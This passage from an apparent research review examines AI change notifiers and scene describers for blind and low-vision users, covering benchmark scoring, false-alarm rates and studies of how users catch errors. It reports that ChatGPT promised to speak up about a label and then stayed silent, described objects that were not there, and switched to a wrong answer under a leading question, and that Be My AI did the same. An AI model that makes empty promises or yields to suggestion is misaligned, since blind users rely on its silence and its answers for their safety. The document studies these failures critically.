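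StateScribe found 85% of the changes with far fewer false alarms than the live version, but the comparison isn't quite fair. StateScribe's prompt tells the model to treat a false alarm as a hundred times worse than a miss, whereas the prompts for the simpler live and video versions tell it to be fairly lenient. Some of the live version's false alarms may therefore come from its instructions and not from its lack of memory. Retesting it with the cautious prompt would help show whether they do. The difference in prompts makes the video version look worse, if anything, because its prompt asked for as many real changes as possible and it still missed most of them.

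### Eighteen questions about an umbrella

A more basic problem with commercial live assistants is that they may never start speaking. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) observed six blind people and two with low vision using ChatGPT's live video for everyday tasks like reading labels and finding an elevator.

One man held up a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label as he rotated the bottle. ChatGPT agreed, but he turned the bottle all the way around and heard nothing. He concluded that the label was unreadable, which was a reasonable guess but not the only possible explanation.

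All eight participants tried to get running descriptions, and none succeeded. One woman asked for alerts about obstacles, signs and elevator doors as she walked. Another participant, suspicious by now, told ChatGPT that it wouldn't describe anything new unless he asked. It replied that it could describe what it saw as he moved, without being asked. When it described the room once and then said nothing more as he panned the camera around, he told the researchers, "See? It's lying to me."

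The participants adapted by repeating short questions. One woman looking for an umbrella asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before she found it. A change notifier should automate this by checking the view at regular intervals and speaking when the answer becomes yes.

Chang and colleagues attribute this to turn-taking. The assistant answers when the user finishes speaking, then waits for the user to speak again. New video may arrive in the meantime, but it doesn't trigger an answer. "I'll let you know when I can see the main label" is natural in conversation, and a language model will readily generate it even if nothing in the software will later check for the label. To follow through, the software would have to store the request, test new frames against it, and speak without a prompt from the user. StateScribe has a version of this, since each new frame can trigger a comparison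 and an announcement.

Such a promise is worse for a user than a refusal, because a user who is told that the assistant will speak up has reason to take its silence to mean that the label hasn't appeared. If the assistant says it can't wait for a label, the user will look for another method.

ChatGPT also reported things that weren't there. It told one participant that there was a staircase behind her, although her camera was pointing forwards and the researchers' video showed no staircase. It told another that the umbrella was in her bed, but the room had no bed. When a third participant asked whether a bottle was really ruby grapefruit and not peppermint citrus, ChatGPT switched from the correct answer to the wrong one and kept giving it even after she asked what the label said. So asking the same assistant "are you sure?" is a poor way to check an announcement, especially if the question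 suggests an answer.

### Live assistants in late 2026

The study tested a product from late 2024, and OpenAI is about to retire live video in ChatGPT. Early reports on Google's equivalent were mixed. In December 2024, a user named Lee described in the AppleVis thread *Our dreams have come true* asking it to look out for a bus stop. It said it would, but then there was "Total silence", though Lee suspected the phone connection was at fault. A similar request worked indoors with a cup. In May 2025, a Pixel 9 Pro owner wrote in *Wo! Google Gemini live is getting close* that Gemini Live described the scene only when prompted, contradicting another user's claim that it would keep giving updates if asked.

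Google's newer Guided Vision mode fixes at least part of the aiming problem. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, reports that the mode launched on October 1 and can prompt the user to pan right, tilt down or step back to get a better view. Google developed it with Aira, a company that provides trained human assistants over video, and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers took part. A change notifier could use similar prompts to fill gaps in its memory during a first visit.

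It is less clear whether Guided Vision has moved beyond turn-taking. Keverenge mentions real-time descriptions and follow-up questions, but no way to leave a request and have the assistant speak later. Continuous monitoring on a phone is possible. For example, Google's *Running Guide agent* monitors the path ahead through a phone on a runner's chest, though it was designed specifically for running.

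Anyone can check a general assistant in a minute or two by repeating the spice bottle test. The tester asks the assistant to speak when a label comes into view, shows it the back of the bottle for a while, and then turns the label towards the camera. The assistant should stay silent until the label appears and speak soon after. A sighted helper should confirm that the label was in the frame. The test is also worth repeating with a wait of several minutes, because real waits, such as for a bus, usually last longer than ten seconds.

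## Measuring the accuracy of change notifications

The spice bottle test shows whether an assistant announces a change at all. Measuring how often its announcements are right requires recordings with many known changes and a rule for deciding which announcements count as correct. A lenient rule can make a mediocre notifier look good.

### Scoring one visit

The tester first writes an answer key that lists each change, its location, and when it first became visible to the camera. This is easiest when testers make the changes themselves, as Chang and colleagues did for their test of StateScribe. Three researchers then labelled the kind and position of each of the 291 changes.

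Each change also needs a time window, as in VIABench. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets such windows for safety warnings. The window opens at the first frame that shows the danger and closes one second before the accident, since a later warning would leave no time to act. It lasts about 7 seconds in a video where an infant starts climbing a crib rail about 8 seconds before falling, but only half a second in one where a car brakes 1.5 seconds before a collision. For a new price, the window could stay open as long as the shopper is at the shelf.

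The tester then compares the announcements with the key. Suppose a shop contains five changes and a notifier makes eight announcements during a visit. Four report real changes early enough to be useful. A fifth gives the correct new price of coffee, but only after the shopper has left the shelf. A sixth repeats one of the first four, and the last two report changes that never happened.

If only the first four count as correct, precision is 4 out of 8 (50%) and recall is 4 out of 5 (80%). If late and repeated announcements count too, precision is 6 out of 8 (75%) and recall is 100%. Researchers often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

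$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the same eight announcements, the strict rule gives an F1 score of 62% and the lenient rule gives 86%. Late and repeated announcements are best reported separately, so that readers can apply their own rule. F1 also weights precision and recall equally by convention, not because of evidence about what users need.

### StateScribe's results

Chang and colleagues recorded eleven visits each to the office, the simulated grocery store and the courtyard. They later scored the same systems on recordings that nine blind or low-vision participants made during the user study. These recordings contained 269 chances to detect a change.

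| System | Recordings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateScribe | Researchers' | 81.3% | 84.9% | 83.1% |
| Live VLM | Researchers' | 28.0% | 70.1% | 40.1% |
| Whole-video model | Researchers' | 67.1% | 17.2% | 27.4% |
| StateScribe | BLV participants' | 74.0% | 79.1% | 76.5% |
| Live VLM | BLV participants' | 18.1% | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| Whole-video model | BLV participants' | 65.3% | 44.7% | 53.0% |

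The participants' recordings are the better guide to real use because they reflect how the system's intended users aim the camera and how fast they walk. StateScribe did somewhat worse on them, although the six-point drop in recall could be chance with samples of this size. The live VLM found as many changes in these recordings as StateScribe did, so StateScribe's only advantage there was fewer false alarms, which may be partly due to its more cautious prompt.

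An announcement can also identify a change correctly but give the wrong location. StateScribe gives directions as hours on a clock face, with twelve o'clock straight ahead, so each hour is 30 degrees. On the researchers' recordings, its average errors were 0.24 hours (about 7 degrees) for direction and 0.68 feet (21 centimetres) for distance. The live VLM's average errors were 1.98 hours and 5.29 feet (1.6 metres). With an error of two hours, it would place a chair that is straight ahead at two o'clock, and the user could walk into the chair while trying to avoid it. The standard deviation of StateScribe's distance errors was more than twice their average, so at least a few of its distances must have been far off.

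Delay is harder to judge from the published figures. StateScribe's average processing time per frame was over a second, but the median was only 0.14 to 0.37 seconds, depending on the place, so a minority of slow frames must account for most of the average. These are probably the frames that the VLM had to compare. If so, the frames that lead to an announcement take longer than the average. A more useful measurement would run from when the change comes into view until the user hears it named, and would include the slowest cases.

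Some tests pause the video while the model works, so their scores don't reflect delay. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *InteractionBench*, a test of when video assistants speak and when they stay silent. Their timing score gives full credit for an immediate response and none for one five seconds late. When they rescored the same responses with the real delays included, the scores of models that run on a company's servers fell by up to 41.5 points out of 100.

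### The scorer and the arithmetic

Chang and colleagues used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge which of StateScribe's announcements matched a real change. This makes it practical to score thousands of outputs, but the scorer can be wrong too. It is also from the same family as Gemini 3 Flash, the model StateScribe uses, and is the same model that they tested on whole videos. They repeated the scoring with GPT-5.5, from a different company, and found similar trends. They suggest human ratings as a further check.

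Song and colleagues compared several candidate AI scorers of this kind with 954 labels that people had checked, and the one they chose agreed with 89.7% of them. If StateScribe's scorer were wrong equally often, the true precision could differ from 81.3% by several points. A developer can check this by having two people score a random sample of about 100 announcements without seeing the AI's scores.

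The paper's raw counts also don't match all of its percentages. StateScribe's total is given as 444 outputs, but the 361 correct and 82 wrong ones add up to 443. A recall of 84.9% means StateScribe found 247 of the 291 changes, but only 235 of its correct outputs were not repeats. Announcements that cover two changes at once might explain the difference between 247 and 235.

Chang and colleagues list 50 of the whole-video model's 82 outputs as correct, including 5 repeats. That would give a precision of 61.0%, rather than the published 67.1%. Both of the model's published percentages would fit if there were 50 correct first announcements plus 5 repeats, for a total of 55 correct outputs. The discrepancy doesn't change the ranking of the three systems, but differences of a few percentage points shouldn't carry much weight.

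### False alarms per hour

Precision doesn't tell a user how often the system will interrupt them for nothing. For that, the tester has to divide the number of false alarms by the length of the recordings. Chang and colleagues don't report this rate, but it can be calculated from their figures. In a separate test of speed and storage, they replayed the recordings ten times, which produced 53,170 frames at one frame per second. One pass therefore lasts about 89 minutes, and StateScribe's 82 wrong announcements work out at:

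$$\frac{82}{89}\times 60\approx 56 \text{ false alarms per hour}$$

That is almost one a minute. The same calculation for the live VLM gives about 760 an hour, or one every five seconds.

StateScribe's precision is still high because the recordings contain so many real changes: 291 in 89 minutes is about 197 an hour. Few places change that fast. If $c$ is the number of real changes per hour, $R$ is recall and $f$ is the number of false alarms per hour, then:

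$$\text{Precision}=\frac{Rc}{Rc+f}$$

With ten real changes an hour, StateScribe would announce 8.5 of them alongside 56 false alarms, so its precision would be 8.5 out of 64.5, or about 13%. This is how precision falls as the base rate falls:

| Real changes per hour | Announced correctly | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 (as in the test) | 167 | 56 | 75% |
| 50 | 42 | 56 | 43% |
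| 10 | 8.5 | 56 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 56 | 1.5% |

The top row is lower than the published 81.3% because the table counts each change once, while the published figure also counts correct repeats.

All of this assumes that the number of false alarms doesn't depend on the number of real changes, and that recall stays the same. The first assumption is probably too pessimistic, because some of the 82 wrong announcements may be garbled descriptions of real changes, which wouldn't occur in an unchanged room. The visits were also only two to four minutes long. StateScribe is designed to avoid comparing a view again once it has announced the changes there, so an hour at one desk might produce fewer false alarms than an hour of short visits. But precision was lower on the BLV participants' recordings, and a busy street could be harder than any of the three test places.

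The 13% is therefore a rough estimate, but the false-alarm rate would have to be much lower to change the conclusion. To reach 80% precision with ten real changes an hour, StateScribe could raise only about two false alarms an hour. With one real change an hour, it could raise only about one false alarm every five hours.

The obvious way to test the assumption is to record return visits on which nothing has changed and count the announcements. The recordings have to be fairly long to show that false alarms are rare. If false alarms occur independently at a steady rate of $f$ per hour, the probability of hearing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-fT}$, which drops to 5% when $fT=3$. A tester who hears no false alarms in an hour and a half can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below two an hour. Showing that it is below one every five hours would take 15 hours without a false alarm. For StateScribe,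 though, even a ten-minute recording would be informative, since a rate of 56 false alarms an hour should produce about nine in that time.

A developer can also set a limit on false alarms that users will accept, then measure how many changes the system catches. *PROVIA* (2026) does this for a system that detects mistakes in a procedure from first-person video. It reports recall at limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 false alarm per minute, with alert thresholds set on separate recordings. On one collection of videos, under the stricter of two scoring rules, the system caught 2.3%, 9.0% and 15.1% of the mistakes at those limits. StateScribe's estimated false-alarm rate is close to the highest limit, 1 per minute. Results in this form would let a buyer compare two notifiers at the same false-alarm rate.

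### A high recall from constant talking

StateScribe's test covers only three places. VIABench, the collection of assistance videos by Liu and colleagues, is much broader, with 761 videos, 14,526 annotations and 47 hours of footage. It tests unprompted reminders about things like obstacles, stairs and crossings, and these don't have to be changes since an earlier visit. These are some of the results, with scores out of 100:

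| Model | Unprompted reminders | Answers to questions | Share of reminder events caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9 | 62.9 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.3 | 58.8 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 56.6 | not reported |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.5 | 39.5 | 43.0% |
| LiveCC | 3.1 | 37.1 | 75.8% |
| StreamingVLM | 0.6 | not reported | 69.2% |

GPT-5 did far better when someone asked it a question than when it had to decide when to speak. Part of the gap may come from the test, which showed the commercial models only one frame at a time for reminders but gave them the video up to that point for questions. GPT-5 also graded the answers, including its own, so its narrow lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro means little. OpenAI and Google have since replaced all three commercial models, so the scores reflect what was available in 2025.

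The scoring method is likely to outlast those models, and it has a serious gap. Its main measure is the share of annotated events for which the model speaks within the time window. If $A$ is the set of all annotated events and $D$ is the set that the model detects in time, the detection rate is:

$$\text{Detection rate}=\frac{|D|}{|A|}$$

A second measure grades each of those detections from 0 to 1 for how well its wording matches the expected reminder, adds up the grades and again divides by $|A|$. Neither formula counts announcements outside every window, so false alarms never lower a model's score.

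LiveCC narrates almost continuously, so it is usually talking when a reminder is due, and it catches 75.8% of the events. No model that had to choose when to speak caught more than 45%. Liu and colleagues recognise that LiveCC's high recall comes from its constant output and not from understanding the task. Its reminder score is only 3.1 because its narration rarely contains the warning that the user needs. But a model that talked just as much and described the scene better would get a high score, even though users would find it too talkative to walk with.

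### How other tests score silence

*EgoPro-Bench* (Ran, Ou and colleagues, 2026) counts false alarms. In its simpler tasks, which concern a particular object or action, the answer key marks every video frame as "Attention" or "Silence", and speaking during a "Silence" frame lowers precision. In the harder tasks, the model has to work out what a simulated user would want to know and should speak once per relevant interval. Any extra response counts as a false alarm.

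One group of these harder tasks is about helping visually impaired people avoid obstacles. Two models had a recall of 100% and a precision of 7.6%, which is presumably the result of speaking at every opportunity. The ten models without special training all had a precision between 7.0% and 8.3%, so they were hardly better at choosing when to speak than a model that always speaks. Training on similar videos raised precision to 36.8% but lowered recall to 32.2%. AI models invented the users and chose the correct moments to speak, so some of the supposed errors may be debatable.

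The results were much better when the model had to watch for a particular object. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the models without special training, reached 90.7% precision and 83.2% recall. The two kinds of task are scored differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that alerts are easier to get right when the user requests them in advance.

*OmniPro* (2026) scores silence in two ways. For models that can only answer questions, the tester asks about an event two to five seconds before it happens, when the model must answer "no", and again within three seconds afterwards, when it must give the right answer. This catches a model that always says yes, but it checks only one silent moment per event. For models that decide for themselves when to speak, every extra response lowers precision. However, a response counts as correct if it comes within three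 seconds before or after the event, so a system could announce that a door has opened while it is still shut and be marked correct.

In the part of OmniPro most like change notification, a model must monitor something, such as the temperature on a dashboard, and report when it changes. Gemini 3 Flash got 35.0% of these changes right in the question format. MiniCPM-o 4.5, which chose when to speak, had an F1 score of 24.3%. Gemini 3 Flash also helped write the test questions, which may have given it an advantage.

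Performance also dropped as the videos went on. Across all tasks, MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 29.1% for events in the first minute and 0.3% for events after the third minute. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 38.5% to 17.9%. A notifier has to work for a whole walk, so a developer should test on long recordings and report the results for late changes separately.

Song and colleagues point out that OmniPro contains no videos in which the requested event never happens. This is a common omission. *TRACE* (2026) reports a "False-alarm Rate", but it covers only responses given before an event that does later occur. *BLIP-Live* (2026) warns that another measure, PAUC, can favour models that speak too often over more cautious ones. Someone comparing products on such scores should therefore check how a system that always speaks would score.

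### Newer results

InteractionBench, published in October 2026, fills this gap with 69 videos in which the event never occurs. It also includes near misses, which look like the event but aren't, the way a simmering pot looks like a boiling one. A script that always speaks scores 98.8 out of 100 for timing but 0 overall. A script that never speaks scores 6.5 overall, all from the videos without an event.

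JoyAI-VL, a system built for live interaction, spoke in 89.9% of the videos without an event. In one video with four green lights to report, Qwen3-VL-8B spoke 104 times. It reported all four lights but spoke too early five times and repeated itself 95 times. JoyAI-VL spoke three times in the same video and missed three of the four lights.

Much of the repetition seems to occur because the models have no record of their earlier replies. Song and colleagues initially prompted Qwen3-VL-8B and similar models every second to decide whether to speak, without including those replies. When they kept the replies in the conversation, all six open models they tested this way made fewer unnecessary announcements, although some missed more events. A change notifier should therefore keep a record of what it has already said.

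PaSBench-Video shows a similar trade-off. Models that caught more dangers generally also raised more false alarms on its 259 videos of safe scenes (a correlation of 0.64). None of the 13 models gave a correct and well-timed first warning in more than 20.0% of the dangerous videos. They were better at telling danger from safety in homes than on the road, where ordinary traffic looks much like the moments before a crash. A notification system for pedestrians may have the same difficulty.

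Other tests from autumn 2026 also show that models are still bad at judging when to speak. In *ProactEgoMem* (2026), which tests unprompted notifications based on first-person video, recall reached 79.5% but precision was almost always below 10%. *SVUBench* (2026) found that models missed between 63.6% and 83.7% of the windows when they should have spoken.

The best results in InteractionBench come from agents, which can use tools to inspect the video before deciding whether to speak. Using only the video up to the moment of each decision, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 61.2 and 59.1 overall. Human volunteers watching live scored 53.6, though the agents did only a subset of the tasks. The agents took about half a minute for each decision, which might be acceptable for announcing a shop's new opening hours but is far too slow for warning the user about a cyclist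 turning into their path.

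## How often blind users catch a wrong description

A false alarm does less harm if the user can tell that it is false. Even with 56 false alarms an hour, users would not cross the road to avoid a barrier they knew wasn't there. But in the closest experiment so far, users caught about half of the software's errors, even though they were holding the objects it described.

### An experiment with fifteen groceries

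Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, had 12 blind and low-vision people test a recognition app at home. The 15 products included Coke and Diet Coke, two flavours of sparkling water, chicken broth and diced tomatoes. Participants first heard the full list. They then picked up one product at a time, photographed it, listened to the name the app gave, and said whether it was right and how certain they were. They went through all the products twice, in a different order the second time, for 30 trials each.

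The app could also answer "Don't know", which it did when its confidence in the most likely product was below 40% or when its confidence was spread too evenly over several products. Participants then took more photos, usually after turning the object to show another side, until the app gave a name. This happened in about 8 of each person's 30 trials. Even so, 24% of the names were wrong.

These are the average numbers of trials per person, with the share in which participants felt certain or very certain of their judgement:

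| | Participant believed the name | Participant rejected the name |
|---|---|---|
| **Name was right** | 21.8 (certain in 90%) | 0.8 (certain in 40%) |
| **Name was wrong** | 3.7 (certain in 84%) | 3.2 (certain in 76%) |

(The four numbers add up to 29.5 and not 30, but the gap is too small to matter. In the paper, "false positive" means a wrong name that the participant believed.)

On average, participants caught 49% of the errors they encountered. The standard deviation was 32 percentage points, so some people caught most of their errors and others very few. When participants rejected a name, they were right about four times out of five. Wrong names that they believed were the bigger problem, because they felt almost as certain of these as of the right ones. Their checking still helped a little, since 86% of the names they believed were right, compared with 76% of all the names the app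 gave.

The same skill would help much less with a notifier that raises mostly false alarms. If users believed half of the false announcements and nearly all of the true ones, then at StateScribe's estimated rates, with ten real changes an hour, they would believe about 8 real changes and 28 false ones. This estimate is pessimistic because people who heard that many false alarms would surely become more suspicious, but developers still shouldn't count on users to make up for low precision.

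Whether participants caught an error depended largely on how different the two products felt. Broth is more liquid than diced tomatoes, so one man easily noticed when the app confused them. Another participant, who was identifying cans of sparkling water, "didn't recognize a mistake until the second similar object appeared" and the app called both cans apricot. She noticed only because she knew the table held one can of each flavour. Participants also knew they were supposed to look for errors, so people using the app in everyday life probably catch fewer.

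Participants didn't catch more errors with practice. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance, while their time per judgement fell from 6.8 seconds to 4.2. They also became less certain, partly because the app sometimes gave the same product different names. Hong and Kacorri don't describe telling participants which answers had been wrong, so participants may have had little to learn from. A second round in the same session is also a poor test of what people learn over months.

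Eight of the 12 participants nevertheless disagreed that errors were hard to identify. This makes sense, because an error doesn't feel hard to identify if you never notice it. In interviews before the test, Hong and Kacorri asked participants about each app they used. In nine cases, participants said they never verified the app's output. One man said of Seeing AI, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it".

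### How people check

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in autumn 2023 about how they verify the descriptions they get from AI apps. All used visual assistance daily or weekly. Many had first tried the apps on things they already knew, to learn where the apps fail. One tested Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar doesn't sell.

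Touch, sound and smell are the quickest checks. One participant can tell beans from corn by shaking the can. Another, whose app identified a package as possibly an ice pop, felt the cellophane and knew it was corn on the cob. These checks fail when two products feel alike, as Coke and Diet Coke do. Hong and Kacorri add that touch and smell are impractical for distant objects or whole scenes.

Context helps blind users catch garbled text, but it works badly when the wrong answer is as plausible as the right one. Alharbi and colleagues' participants know that "dot corn" is "dot com" and that "Heetos" are Cheetos. But when one participant's work document gave the date "10/01", meaning January 10, Seeing AI read it out as a deadline of October 1.

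A second photo can correct an error caused by glare or a bad angle. One of the six people interviewed for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes three or four pictures and believes the answer "bottle" if it comes up three times. Three matching answers are good evidence that the object is a bottle but weaker evidence of what's in it, because a model that confuses two similar labels may do so from every angle.

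**A second app** may contradict the first without showing which is right. When one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants photographed a room, one app reported a clock and the other a hat. Agreement between apps can also be misleading. When Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested product descriptions for *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT all used OpenAI models of the GPT-4 class, so someone who checked one of these apps against another may have been using nearly the same model twice.

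It is better to check a description against something that doesn't depend on a model's reading of a picture. One participant in Sakib and colleagues' study scans the barcode first, then checks whether the AI's description matches. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study used Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone, then called that number to see if the phone would ring. The call reached the school counsellor instead.

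A sighted person can settle most questions about a description, but only if one is available and the user is willing to ask. Some of Alharbi and colleagues' participants ask only about important matters, or ask in passing. One, for example, gets a driver to confirm the colour of a shirt. More than half of the 86 blind and low-vision people Garg and colleagues surveyed said they check product descriptions with a sighted person "rarely" or less often.

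Most of these checks were for something within reach. They are much less useful for a change that is far away, depends on how things used to be, or is already over:

| Check | A new sign across the road | A price that was lower last week | A cyclist who has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Touch or smell** | Only after crossing | No | No |
| **Sound** | No | No | Only if the user heard the cyclist |
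| **Context** | Sometimes | Yes, if the user remembers the old price | Rarely |
| **Second photo or app** | Yes, if the sign is legible from there | For the new price only | No |
| **Sighted person** | Yes | For the new price, and the old one if they remember it | Only if they were watching |

Descriptions of things that soon move away, such as a passing cyclist, are the hardest to check. In *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* (2021), which tested glasses that tell blind people about passers-by, seven participants pointed out that they had no guaranteed way to verify what they heard. One thought the system had "goofed" once, but couldn't tell whether there had been more people in the hallway. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) notes that checking a spoken answer about a place takes another person, another device or another trip, "and by then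 the answer is gone".

A notifier could bring back some of these checks by keeping the pictures it compares. StateScribe already stores dated snapshots of objects. If users could send the earlier and current pictures to a volunteer, or to a model from a different company, someone could still check last week's price or the cyclist. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study wanted a similar feature, a way to save Be My AI's answers and compare them later. However, the system would have to keep pictures of people's homes and of strangers in the street.

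### An explanation for every mistake

People don't always reject a description that sounds wrong. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind people go through 14 tweets with automatic picture captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that some captions would be wrong and explained how to interpret phrases like "I'm not really sure".

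Participants still made up stories to fit the wrong captions. One tweet was about why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people, and its picture of two copies of the statue of David was captioned as a person with a tennis racquet. One man concluded that the person was a tennis player and might be gay. One woman said she trusted the captions only 50%, and she normally asked her daughter before sharing a picture. But when a caption described a photo of Hillary Clinton as showing a skateboarder, she said, "I probably would have just retweeted it".

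MacLeod and colleagues then surveyed 100 blind and visually impaired people online, who rated their trust in the captions at 3.9 out of 5 on average. On a three-point scale, they trusted captions that clashed with the tweet almost as much as captions that matched it (1.9 versus 2.0), though they were a little more suspicious of the clashing ones when the wording stressed the chance of error. These ratings don't show how many wrong captions people would have caught. Some of the captions that matched the tweet were also wrong, including one that described two otters as a bear.

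Users can explain away such errors even more easily when they come from a change notifier. In *Say It My Way*, in which 11 blind people used Be My AI for ten days, one participant asked for the expiry date on a bag of salad and got "February 2024". She knew it couldn't be that old. But if a notifier reports that a chair has moved or that coffee costs more, remembering the old position or price gives the user no reason to doubt the report, because somebody may have moved the chair and prices do go up.

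Users may also reject a correct description. Participants in *SceneScout* judged descriptions of streets partly by whether they matched places they knew and stayed consistent over time. A correct change notification fails both tests, because it contradicts what the user knows and differs from the previous description. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study doubted Be My AI when it described a vending machine in the staff room, having never come across one in other schools. A coworker confirmed that it was there. Without that confirmation, the participant might have dismissed a correct description.

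### Blaming the photo

Users who do notice an error often blame themselves, which Sakib and colleagues call a "self-blame bias". "It's garbage in, garbage out," one of their participants said, explaining that the AI can't identify an object if the lighting or distance is wrong. Sakib and colleagues interviewed only six people, but some of Alharbi and colleagues' participants also blamed themselves. One wondered whether the inaccuracy was "really more my picture taking skills".

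Is this really a bias? Garg and colleagues tested how much the photo matters. They took 1,859 pictures of products that blind people had photographed and asked four models to describe them. Researchers then checked all 7,436 descriptions by hand. These are the shares they marked correct:

| Photo | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
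| Rotated | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Badly framed | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blurred | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| All three flaws | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All flawed photos | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

So participants are right that the photo matters a great deal. Of the flawed photos, 59% had more than one flaw, and GPT-4.1 described only 69.4% of those correctly. To count as correct, a description also had to include details like the brand and flavour, so some of the failures were omissions rather than false statements. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

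Poor photos only partly explain the errors. Garg and colleagues used only pictures that most human describers could recognise, so the information was usually there and the models failed to use it. When a label is illegible, a model could report that instead of naming the wrong product, so users aren't responsible for a confident wrong answer even if they took a blurry photo.

Most users can't tell whether an error came from their photo or from the system. Garg and colleagues asked survey respondents how confident they were that they knew why the tool had rejected a photo. On average, they were between "slightly" and "somewhat" confident. Knowing the cause would be harder still with a notifier, because the camera runs while users walk and they don't know which frame led to the announcement. A user who blames a false alarm on poor aim will try to hold the phone better next time and keep trusting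 the system as much as before.

A notifier also needs a good photo from each of two visits. Suppose it reads a label correctly from 75% of flawed photos, roughly GPT-4.1's rate for whole products, and that errors on the two visits are independent. It would then read both labels correctly only 56% of the time ($0.75^2$). At 98.5%, the rate for clean photos, it would read both correctly 97% of the time. A misreading on either visit can cause a false alert about a price change, and a better photo today won't fix a misreading from last week.

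### Over-trust or sensible caution?

Other studies describe cautious users. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants double-checked medicine but said of a can of soda, "I don't care if it is Coke or Pepsi". In *Say It My Way*, participants relied on Be My AI for food and clothing but asked a sighted person about medication. One participant asked about colours several times to see if the answer stayed the same. Another preferred human help when cones blocked her path, and a third wouldn't use the app in the street because it would distract her from her surroundings. Alharbi and colleagues' participants avoided tasks that are hard to verify, such as looking for stains on clothes. Participants in a small diary study, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), rated their trust at 3.75 out of 5.

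Yet some participants in *Say It My Way* also accepted wrong readings of complicated layouts, such as microwave control panels, where checking was difficult. One assumed that the app wouldn't invent information. When Be My AI read the price of a dog bed as $699.90, another asked whether the price was $69.99, and the app changed its answer to match. That was the right price, but the app may have repeated his suggestion without processing the picture again.

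Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. MacLeod and colleagues and Hong and Kacorri knew the right answers, so they could see which errors people believed. The evidence that users are cautious comes mostly from asking them about their habits, and people can't report errors they didn't notice. In both studies that observed errors, people described themselves more favourably than their behaviour justified. The woman with the skateboarder normally checked with her daughter, and most of Hong and Kacorri's participants thought errors were easy to spot. The two findings are compatible, because people can be sensible about when to check and still miss many of the errors in what they hear.

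The tasks differed too. People say they don't bother to check things like soft drinks and tweets, so the experiments don't show how many errors users would catch on a medicine box. Low stakes can't fully explain the missed errors, though, because Hong and Kacorri's participants were trying to find errors and still missed half.

People are not consistently careful when the stakes are high. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 69% said they would mostly use AI alone to read a food label. The share fell to 37% for allergen information, which suggests more caution when the risk is higher. But 45% would mostly use AI alone for a medication label, despite warnings from several of these tools. Only 31% would do so to compare two products side by side, which is much less dangerous, so people seem to consider what AI is good at as well as what could go wrong.

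To match their caution to the stakes, users also need to know the stakes in advance. One respondent's AI tool described canned pears as canned peaches. A can of fruit doesn't seem like something to double-check, but her husband is very allergic to peaches, and he could have been in danger if the tool had described peaches as pears.

The study period explains less, since over-trust was found from 2017 to 2026, not only with early, unfamiliar tools. Experience probably helps somewhat. The *Say It My Way* participant who said she had no problem trusting AI was using this kind of tool for the first time, while the regular users in Alharbi and colleagues' study had learned what to doubt. But better models may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. One of those regular users laughed when an app called her cat a rattlesnake, but a description of pears as peaches is much less obviously wrong.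 None of these studies measured whether users now catch a larger or smaller share of errors than they did ten years ago.

Both readings suggest that users won't check most false alarms from a change notifier. A moved chair or a new price usually isn't important enough to verify, and a cyclist turning into the path leaves no time. Users are most likely to check announcements like a closed pavement or a missing landmark, where a mistake leads to a detour or a wrong turn and there is still time to ask someone.

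## Weighing a false alarm against a missed change

A developer can set a notifier to send fewer alerts, which reduces false alarms, or more alerts, which reduces missed changes. Reducing both usually takes a better model or camera. The right balance depends on how serious each error is for the user, and this differs so much between kinds of change that no single setting suits them all.

### What each error costs

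| Change | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier closes the pavement | Crossing the road for nothing, or asking a passer-by about a barrier that isn't there | A collision, or a walk back to the last crossing |
| A chair has moved at home | A few seconds of feeling for it | A fall |
| The usual coffee costs more | Choosing another brand, or a needless question to staff | Paying more than intended |
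| The bench that marks a turning has gone | Doubt about being on the right street | Walking past the turning |
| The bus stop has moved | Leaving the right stop | Waiting at the wrong one |
| The crossing signal has changed to walk | Stepping into traffic | Waiting for the next walk signal |

A participant in the study by Chang and colleagues followed a maps app to a bus stop that had moved "a couple of hundred feet" and had to walk around to find it.

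The user has to listen to every false alarm, and outdoors the speech can mask the sound of a car. If the reported object isn't there, the user may search for it by hand. Four participants in *Touvigation* (2026), which tested a system that guides blind and low-vision people to objects in unfamiliar rooms, felt that "groping around" or touching the wrong thing in front of others could look awkward. A false alarm can also make the user less likely to believe the next announcement.

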